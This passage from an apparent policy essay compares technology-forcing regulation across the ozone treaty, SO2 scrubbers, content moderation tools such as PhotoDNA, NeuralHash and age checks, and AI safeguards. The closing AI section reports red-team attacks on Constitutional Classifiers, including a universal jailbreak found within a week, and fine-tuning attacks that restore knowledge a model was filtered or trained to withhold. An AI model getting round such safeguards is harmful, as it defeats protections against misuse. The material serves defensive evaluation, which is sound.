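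Dugoua partly addressed this problem by looking separately at six substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as cleaning precision parts. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them too, so pressure from shoppers is unlikely to explain the increase. But the same scientific news could have convinced companies that national governments were about to ban CFCs, and the test cannot separate that expectation from the effect of the treaty.

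The estimates also combine the effect of the 1987 signing with the effects of everything that followed from it, including ratification, later amendments and new national laws. The rise in patents was clear before governments first tightened the treaty in 1990, so the amendments cannot have started it, though they may have kept it going. Some of the early patents may have come from projects that began in 1986, when companies could already expect a rule. The evidence is therefore stronger that binding limits, or the prospect of them, led to the research than that the signing itself did.

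Another weakness is that the list of molecules dates from after the treaty and may favour substitutes that companies were already pursuing. However, few other molecules were chemically plausible, because a replacement had to behave much like a CFC.

DuPont's history supports Dugoua's conclusion. The company knew of promising molecules in 1980, dropped them when the threat of regulation faded, and returned to the same molecules when the threat revived.

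### An easy half and a hard half

Both accounts of the treaty are partly right, because some cuts were much easier than others. In 1987 a team of experts from five countries, working for EPA, estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, and found that containing and recycling existing refrigerants and solvents would be cheaper and faster. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) concluded that the world could make the first 50% cut at little or no net cost, even without new chemicals. Sprays could use other propellants, and many factories could waste less.

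The common account fits the 1987 target fairly well but fits the rest of the phase-out badly. Refrigeration, air conditioning and insulating foam needed new chemicals or redesigned equipment, and in 1989 the final toxicity results for the chemicals were at least two years away. Several companies had nonetheless begun building factories to make them.

The treaty required governments to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, using advice from expert panels. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, organised the panels in 1988. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) says that Tolba protected the panels from political censorship. Tolba also encouraged experts from companies and armed forces to join the technology panel, especially those whose organisations had pledged to give up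 ozone-depleting chemicals. Stephen Andersen co-chaired that panel, so this is an insider's account.

Choosing members this way gave the panel people with practical knowledge of the alternatives, but it could also have made its findings too optimistic. Later events suggest that they were, if anything, too cautious:

- In 1989 the panel said that countries could cut CFC use by 95% to 98% by 2000. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to a complete phase-out by that year.
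- Governments then asked how much sooner they could finish. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) said that progress had been faster than predicted and that costs were generally lower than in 1989. World CFC use was already 40% below its 1986 level. Developed countries could virtually eliminate the controlled chemicals between 1993 and 1997.
- In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the developed countries' deadline for CFCs forward to 1996.

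In 1991 the panel warned that moving the deadline from 2000 to 1997, though feasible, could cost several billion dollars in refrigeration and air conditioning, mostly because owners would have to replace or convert equipment early. It also listed conditions, such as an adequate supply of HCFCs, and said that some medical inhalers might need longer.

Governments sometimes agreed to phase out chemicals before anyone had demonstrated an adequate substitute. In 1989 no other chemical could match halons, which put out fires but destroy ozone, yet the London agreement set an end date for them too. Users then found that they could cut much of their demand by not releasing halons in training and tests, and by saving existing stocks for essential equipment.

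Dugoua adds this kind of learning to Barrett's model by letting further cuts become less expensive as countries make the earlier ones. Suppose governments will accept cuts that cost up to $4 a kilogram. Half of current use would cost $1 a kilogram to eliminate and the other half $10, so they agree to a 50% cut and reject a ban. If companies' research under the first agreement lowers the $10 cost to $3, the same governments will accept a ban at the next review.

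Patents on new chemicals capture only part of that learning. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to fluorinated substitutes such as HFCs. Other methods, better containment and doing without accounted for the rest. Electronics companies, for example, moved to water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result.

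### Scrubbers for sulphur dioxide

Power plant scrubbers are a second case in which most of the inventing came after the rule, although London power stations used them from 1926. A scrubber brings a plant's exhaust into contact with a material such as wet limestone, which absorbs sulphur dioxide. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found no more than four relevant US patents in any year before 1970, even though the federal government had funded research since 1955. Congress required national air quality standards in 1970, and after that the number never fell below 76 a year.

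In 1971 EPA set an emissions limit for new power plants under the "adequately demonstrated" test, when only three commercial scrubbers were running on US plants. Electricity companies sued, arguing that the technology was not ready. EPA had limited evidence and feared that its standard would not survive repeated challenges, so it paid for large prototypes to demonstrate the technology and sharply increased its research spending in the mid-1970s.

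Early scrubbers were unreliable, and deposits blocked them so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Operators gradually learned the chemistry, and operating costs fell by about 17% each time the electricity generated at plants with scrubbers doubled. The capital cost of a standard scrubber halved over twenty years, and new models eventually removed 95% or more of the sulphur dioxide.

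Taylor and colleagues also compared patents with the timing of laws and with public research spending. In their longest series, the laws explained 39% of the variation in patenting and the spending explained 4%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers had to decide how long each law would have influenced inventors, and they had no comparison group like Dugoua's. Patent counts also leave out some of what public money achieved. EPA's test site in Kentucky was central to developing the scrubbers now in use, and its results helped defend the standard.

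Taylor and colleagues warn against funding research and waiting for the technology to mature before requiring anything. Scrubbers had existed for more than forty years by 1970, but without a requirement to install them, few American companies had a reason to improve them.

### The version of premise 3 that survives

Both histories support a sequence in which a partial demonstration justifies a modest but binding rule, the rule creates a market that pays for better techniques, and those techniques justify a stricter rule. Neither supports the simple version of premise 3, in which someone proves that a technique works and lawmakers then require it.

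The ozone treaty had features that made this sequence more likely. It scheduled reviews, and it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so companies could not expect to escape the limits by moving production. Producers who had invested in substitutes also gained from faster deadlines, and in 1991 DuPont executives encouraged EPA to bring the phase-out forward. Without that investment, producers would have had reason to keep their progress from the panels.

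It also helped that the first half of the cuts was cheap and that the ozone hole had alarmed the public. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and commercial incentives all had to align. A regulator with no cheap first step, or no public pressure to take it, may never start the sequence.

Repeated tightening also creates a risk for the companies that respond to it. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and warned Congress in 1990 that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment. Congress limited them that year anyway, and the Copenhagen agreement limited them internationally in 1992. In 2016 governments agreed to cut back HFCs as well, because these are powerful greenhouse gases.

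## Content moderation duties and the tools they rely on

Regulators of online services can't count posts the way officials enforcing the ozone treaty could count tonnes of CFCs. They have to rely on software that classifies what people post, because large services receive far more material than staff could check. While a poor scrubber only lets some sulphur dioxide through, a poor content filter misses illegal posts and also removes lawful ones or gets an innocent person reported to the police. Companies can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

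Since 2019, lawmakers in Britain, the EU and Australia have written content moderation duties that depend on software tools. Some of these tools had worked for more than a decade by then, while others had worked only as prototypes.

### Matching known images of child abuse

In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds copies of child abuse images that investigators have already identified. The program measures how brightness changes across a grid laid over the picture, turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a hash, and looks for similar hashes in a database of known images. It uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when someone crops or resizes the picture, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel. PhotoDNA does not interpret what a picture shows, so it can't find an abusive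 image that is missing from the database.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) calls PhotoDNA the most widely used tool of its kind and puts its rate of false matches at no more than 1 in 50 billion. That figure comes from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Farid, one of the tool's inventors.

Error rates from live services look worse, partly because they are calculated differently. At Google, human reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that hash matching flagged in 2023 (1.1%) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (0.5%). These rates are shares of the flagged items, whereas Farid's figure is a share of all the images checked, so both could be right. Some errors may also start in the database. If an analyst adds a lawful picture by mistake, the software will correctly match every copy of it.

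The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to take proportionate measures against illegal content and leaves the detail to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Section 41 of the Act requires Ofcom to issue codes of recommended measures, according to the government's *Explanatory memorandum*. The first codes, issued in March 2025, recommend hash matching for services at high risk of carrying child abuse images. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* notes that these services include smaller file-hosting services, which offenders are particularly likely to use.

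A code may name a technique, as a design standard does, but companies can choose another method. Figueiredo (2026) explains in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines* that a service that does so must show that its alternative meets the same duty. Most companies will probably find it easier to install the recommended tool.

In May 2026, Ofcom confirmed that it would extend hash matching to intimate images shared without consent. It suggests that services use a shared database such as StopNCII.

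PhotoDNA was demonstrated about 15 years before the British duty, and many large platforms adopted it voluntarily in between. Doubt about feasibility therefore can't have been the main obstacle for most of that period, which counts against premise 1 here. The working tool did make it easy for Ofcom to be specific once Parliament had acted. Ofcom's code mattered most to services that had not adopted hash matching voluntarily. After Ofcom began enforcement against file-sharing sites in 2025, some installed hash matching and others blocked British visitors.

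### How rare material multiplies false alarms

Hash matching can only find known images. To find new ones, companies use classifiers, programs trained on examples to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Because such pictures are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag more innocent pictures than abusive ones.

Suppose a service handles a billion images a day and one in a million is illegal. A classifier detects 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones:

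illegal images = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000

true hits = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If each flag took 30 seconds to review, the service would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. At the error rate claimed for PhotoDNA, the same service would have one false alarm every 50 days.

One in a million is a realistic figure. Microsoft told the Commission that it processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as child abuse material, or 2.7 in a million. The true share may be higher, because Microsoft could count only what it found.

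The same arithmetic shows a problem with how the Commission describes classifiers. It reports that Thorn, a charity that builds detection tools, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the false positive rate is the share of lawful images that the tool flags. If the tool detects 90% of illegal images, both figures can be true only if about one image in ten is illegal. On the service in the example, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of about 0.09%. Reaching 99% precision there would require a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 110 million.

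A regulator who sees only a precision figure can't tell how a classifier would perform on an ordinary messaging service. The developer would also have to report the false positive rate and how common illegal material was in the test data.

### Copyright filters and "best efforts"

YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007. Copyright owners upload reference copies of their songs and films. The system computes a fingerprint of each and compares every new video with the collection. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, take its advertising revenue or track how many people watch it. By 2018 Google said it had spent more than $100 million on the system.

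Content ID is very good at finding copies. In the first half of 2021 it produced most of YouTube's 722 million copyright claims, and uploaders disputed only about 0.5% of them. But YouTube's figures show that uploaders won about 60% of those disputes, which means around 2.2 million mistaken claims in six months. That is a minimum, since some uploaders with a good case will not have known how to dispute a claim or will not have thought it worth the trouble.

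Many of these errors occur when the fingerprint correctly matches a work but the use is lawful. Content ID had shown that software could recognise a work, but not that it could determine whether a particular use infringed copyright. The same ten seconds of a film may infringe copyright in one video and be lawful in another that reviews or parodies it. A known child abuse image, by contrast, is illegal in almost any setting, so a match is nearly always enough to establish that the content is illegal.

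The European Commission's 2016 proposal for a new copyright directive referred to "effective content recognition technologies". Many people protested against upload filters, and the final 2019 text no longer mentioned such technologies. Under Article 17, a platform is liable for unlicensed works that its users upload unless it has made "best efforts", meeting "high industry standards of professional diligence", to get a licence and to keep out works that the owners have identified. The article also requires that lawful quotations, reviews and parodies stay online, and it imposes no general duty on platforms to monitor what users post.

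The demonstration came twelve years before the directive, but the directive still set out a principle instead of a specific rule. Premise 3 failed here because naming the tool had become politically risky, even though nobody doubted that it could find copies.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the main filtering provisions. In April 2022 the court upheld them, while accepting that large platforms couldn't practically comply without automatic filters. But it held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would breach freedom of expression, and that platforms can't be required to block material if they would have to assess its legality themselves. Under these limits, filters can be used to block clear copies but not most parodies.

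Germany had already tried to write a rule that software could apply. Its 2021 law presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone's work, combines it with other material and takes only a small amount, such as 15 seconds of film or 160 characters of text. Platforms generally have to leave such an upload online until they have decided any complaint about it. Software can measure a clip's length, but length alone doesn't determine whether the clip is lawful, since a 15-second clip may still infringe and a 20-second parody may be allowed.

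Google campaigned hard against Article 17 in 2018, although rivals without a filter would have found it harder to comply. The article also made YouTube itself liable for unlicensed uploads and strengthened record companies in fee negotiations, which may have outweighed Google's advantage over those rivals.

### The Australian age assurance trial

In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The duty took effect on 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms may not make government identity documents the only way to prove age.

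The government had set aside money for a trial of age checks in May 2024, before it announced the ban, but the results came out nine months after parliament had voted, so they could influence how platforms complied but not whether the law passed. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F*, by the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British company that ran the trial, covers only whether the technology could support an age limit and leaves the decision on setting one to policymakers.

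Australia's age assurance trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The technologies fell into three groups. Age verification checks a date of birth against a document or official record, and age inference draws on other known facts about a person. Age estimation usually analyses a photograph of the face, so people don't have to identify themselves, but its errors depend heavily on the person's age.

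The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports how seven estimation systems performed together when they had to decide whether someone was at least 13:

| True age | Wrong decisions | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | Let in |
| 11 | 47% | Let in |
| 12 | 63% | Let in |
| 13 | 24% | Turned away |
| 14 | 10% | Turned away |
| 15 | 6% | Turned away |
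| 16 | 1% | Turned away |

The same volume's results contradict its statement elsewhere that systems with an age limit of 13 reliably reject children aged 11 and 12. The headline average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years is also flattering, because it covers only the best systems. Across all seven, the average error for people under 19 ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 years, depending on their age. The trial also found more false positives among people with darker skin.

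With a limit of 16, the systems turned away 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds. The testers recommend a buffer, where a platform accepts an estimate only if it is well above or below the limit and otherwise asks for a second kind of proof. They found that errors became rare only when the estimate was above 19 or 20, or below 12 or 13. Most teenagers fall between those ages. Face estimation can therefore spare most adults from showing a document, but it often can't settle the cases the Australian law is about.

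The testers acknowledged this in places, calling it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin of error. The government described age assurance as "practical and achievable", which is true of the whole set of methods if platforms combine them and accept the inconvenience. Critics had less confidence in the process. Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* reported that the preliminary findings of June 2025 included no data on accuracy. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* said that the chair of a digital rights group resigned from the trial's advisory board that August, partly over claims that the group thought were contradicted by the evidence.

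### The first months of the under-16 law

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 42.1% had an account on at least one restricted platform, down from 52.4% just before the law took effect. But 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

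The law covers accounts, but children can watch a lot of material on some platforms without one. The second figure is therefore weaker evidence that companies broke the law than headlines about "8 in 10" teenagers suggested. It is better evidence against premise 5, because children who watch without an account still see much of what worried parliament and may lose the protective settings of a teenager's account. The survey also had no comparison group, so the fall in accounts may have had other causes.

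Inaccurate technology may not have been the main problem. eSafety blamed platforms for failing to introduce effective checks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). A commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) supports that. Only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned for an age check, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. If those answers are accurate, about 15% of children had fooled a scan, while more than two-thirds had never been scanned.

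The phrase "reasonable steps" lets platforms argue about how often they must check users' ages. The trial would have supported a more precise duty, such as requiring a second proof of age from anyone whose estimated age falls inside the buffer. Hearings on legal challenges to the law were due in November 2026.

### Apple's design for scanning photos on the phone

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, so the company that carries it can't compare its contents with a database. Client-side scanning is the proposed way round this. The user's phone checks a picture before encrypting it or after decrypting it.

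In August 2021 Apple announced a design for scanning photos on users' phones, the most detailed that any large company had published. It covered photos being uploaded to iCloud, which Apple could already decrypt at the time, but not messages. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, called a NeuralHash, compare it with a database of known abuse images, and attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo. Apple could read the matching records only after an account had reached about 30 matches, and its staff would review those photos before reporting anyone.

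The threshold of 30 matches was a clever way to limit false alarms. Apple assumed that NeuralHash might wrongly match one photo in a million. Someone with 100,000 photos would then have 0.1 false matches on average, and practically no chance of reaching 30 by accident. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

That calculation assumes errors happen independently. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and deliberately produced harmless pictures with matching hashes. An attacker might have sent someone dozens of them. Other critics objected that a government could order Apple to add political images to the database, a risk that no accuracy test could have ruled out. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The Commission's 2025 report nevertheless lists NeuralHash among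 the tools in use.

### A British power that waits for a tool

The Online Safety Act bars Ofcom from using its codes to recommend automated scanning of private messages, but section 121 lets Ofcom order an individual company to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom or a body it appoints can accredit a tool only if the tool meets minimum accuracy standards that a minister has approved. No such standards existed when the Act passed in October 2023. In September 2023, a minister had told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where it was technically feasible.

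This is technology-following regulation, like California's two-device law. But California's mandate started automatically, whereas Ofcom must first decide that each order is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop a suitable tool, which adds an element of technology-forcing.

The Act sets a standard for accuracy, but a tool could meet it and still put the confidentiality of messages at risk. In 2021 the government paid for five prototypes to detect abuse material on encrypted services. Academic evaluators concluded that nobody could guarantee the confidentiality of messages if software inspected all of them before encryption.

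### The EU's child abuse regulation

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to detect abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Nobody had yet shown that a service could do this on a large scale without weakening its security. The European Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages in 2023, and the member states eventually did the same, as *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) explains. The member states' position of November 2025 also dropped the duty to scan private messages in general. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who thought the position would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

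Voluntary scanning needs its own legal basis, because EU privacy law otherwise protects the confidentiality of messages. In March 2026, Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary basis, which lapsed on 3 April. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted a replacement on 24 July. It lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*).

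Negotiators were still arguing over the permanent regulation in early December. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, reports that they had provisionally excluded encrypted content. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search other messages for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children for sexual purposes). Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance by a judge.

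That provisional agreement soon looked less secure. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the provisions on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns on the issue, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had just signed an open letter against untargeted scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought this far from certain.

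Parliament's approach would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose one in 100 images sent by the suspects is illegal, instead of one in a million. In every million images, the classifier from the earlier example would then find 9,000 of the 10,000 illegal ones and wrongly flag 990 lawful ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. But investigators would miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects. Child protection groups make that point when they ask for a permanent legal basis for broader voluntary detection.

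Better software could answer some of the opposition, but not all of it. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. People who hold that view object to searching everyone's messages without suspicion, which a more accurate scanner would still do.

### What a large company's tool proves about small ones

Running a content filter takes software, a reference database and people to review the results. A large company's success shows that all three can work together, but a small company still has to find out which of them it can get.

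Hash matching is the easiest of these tools to share. Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free to qualifying organisations, and charities maintain the hash databases. The Commission reports that a 2023 version searches about 350 times faster and makes matching cheaper. Discord has also published its own detection classifier as open-source software. These companies lose little by sharing, since few people choose a messaging service for its filter.

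Staff are harder to share. At the 0.1% false positive rate from the earlier example, a service with a million images a day would get about 1,000 false alarms daily, enough to occupy one full-time reviewer. It would find roughly one illegal image a day. The workload per image is the same as for the giant service, but a small company may have only a handful of employees.

Content ID is much weaker evidence of what small companies can do. They can't use YouTube's system, though other suppliers sell tools for matching music and film. Article 17 therefore partly exempts services that are less than three years old and have a turnover below €10 million. Until they pass 5 million monthly visitors, they mostly only have to seek licences and remove works when an owner complains. The directive also requires authorities to consider the cost of suitable tools.

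Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* bases coverage on risk as well as size. Its hash-matching measure for intimate images covers high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and high-risk file-sharing and pornography services of any size. This avoids a weakness of exempting services by size alone, which can leave offenders a convenient place to move to.

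The Australian trial gives better evidence about small companies in one respect, because it tested products that any platform could buy. It also found that some customers did not know how to set the thresholds and buffers, and that suppliers often gave them too little guidance. A small platform could therefore buy a good tool and get poor results.

### Wrongful removals and changing tactics

Hash matching has the best test results of the four tools, so it should be the easiest case for confirming premise 5, that the rule reduces harm. But the available records, mostly from voluntary scanning in the EU, are surprisingly poor.

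Meta reported acting on 3.6 million items from EU users in 2023. Users appealed about 254,500 of those decisions, and Meta restored about 11,600 items, which is 0.3% of the total and nearly 5% of those appealed. Nobody knows how many of the rest were mistakes, since some people may not appeal against an accusation of this kind even when it is false. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. At Yubo, a social app for young people that also looks for grooming and new images, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases flagged in 2024.

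The benefits are also hard to measure. The Commission says that the reports helped identify thousands of children and that companies removed millions of images and videos, which spares victims from having that material circulate further. But it could not link the reports to convictions. It concluded that the data were insufficient to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate.

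Meanwhile, offenders' methods have changed. The main US clearing house for these reports received 4,700 involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. A newly generated image has no hash in any database. The files the clearing house received concerning the EU fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, while reports of grooming rose from about 7,700 to 106,000. The fall in files could mean that people shared less abuse material or companies detected less of it. Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, which may account for part of the fall.

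Keeping better records would cost little compared with building a better classifier. In November 2024 the Commission adopted a standard form for companies to report their errors. None of the five companies that reported for that year used it. They said it had arrived too late.

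## AI safety methods whose costs have been measured

Researchers have published both the effect and the cost of a few AI safeguards, usually in more detail than social media companies have given for their content filters. The best-documented methods remove dangerous material from a model's training data or screen its conversations once it is in use. Both address misuse, where a person wants the model's help to do harm. Far fewer figures exist for safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

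The choice of safeguard also depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights closed runs the model on its own computers and can put filters around it. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it without filters and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Open-weight models therefore need safeguards that are part of the model itself.

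### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous questions tends to hide its knowledge without removing it. A few hundred steps of further training can usually restore the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

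Their filter has two stages. The first is a word search for technical terms, which a language model listed from 24,453 documents on biology that could have dangerous uses. This search cleared the roughly 92% of training documents that contained few or none of those terms. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, selected which of the rest to remove. The classifier can distinguish a dangerous paper from an ordinary biology textbook that uses the same words.

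The classifier stage used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per processor-hour, the run would cost about $7,200.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the filtering for these models was cruder than the two-stage design. In pretraining, they removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total, and they used the classifier only on a smaller final batch of data for one version. They therefore probably removed more good documents than they needed to.

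The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that stands in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version that doesn't show the model all the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

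The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. That is more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, withstood. It is still not much training, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

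Filtering has two important limits. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together. Second, filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this difference arises because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge.

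### Whether filtering works on larger models

The largest open models in late 2026 had more than 400 times as many parameters as the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering should take a smaller share of the computation at that size, because training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, while the computation for filtering depends only on the amount of text. A model with 69 billion parameters trained on the same text would need ten times as much computation as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so the same filter would add about 0.08%.

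The effect of data filtering is harder to predict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. The tests used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model performed about as well on medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. But that model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger models is uncertain.

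*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unsettled how well filtering training data works for larger models. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might do more damage. They can also work out facts that no single document states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer has to train a model to see whether the filter worked, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such experiments as costly, slow and prone to error.

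Frontier developers might already know some of the answers. By 2025 several had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. That fits the earlier prediction that companies gain little from publicising a method competitors can easily copy, though developers are generally secretive about training data.

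### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of a late cut

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried removing hacking material from the training of a much larger model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The model's general coding skills were kept. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

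Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training without the cuts would have added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. By its own measurements, Moonshot met its stated aim, since the released model scored below an existing open model and the uncut version would have scored above it. But that aim is a weak safety standard, because the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

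The small effect doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has many of the skills needed to exploit them, and a filter that removed programming would ruin the product.

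Moonshot's model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The model is evidently still strong at coding after the cuts, but measuring the safeguard's effect would also require the uncut version's score on that test.

Governments have tested both generations. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that K3 solved 32% of a different set of exploitation tasks, close to Moonshot's figure for K3. That December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched one of the strongest closed models of June on three simulated networks. These evaluations measured how capable the released model is, but only Moonshot has compared it with the uncut version.

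### Classifiers that screen questions and answers

A company that keeps its weights closed can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop the model from revealing it. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise forbidden subjects. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is not, then uses a language model to generate many example conversations from it and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's question, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, the company can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

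*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers increased the computation needed to answer users by 23.7%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase measures how often the classifiers cause harmless requests to be refused, though 19 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The best-known evidence of robustness came from an earlier prototype. Outside participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions about a forbidden subject. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be useful. Evidence for the version with the attractive cost figures came mainly from automated tests, in which it cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic put a version online for a public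 challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week. A regulator should therefore ask whether the robustness and cost figures come from the same version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper design that checks conversations in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing its answer. It costs almost nothing to run on every conversation. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The average cost is:

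overhead = cost of first stage + (share sent on × cost of second stage)

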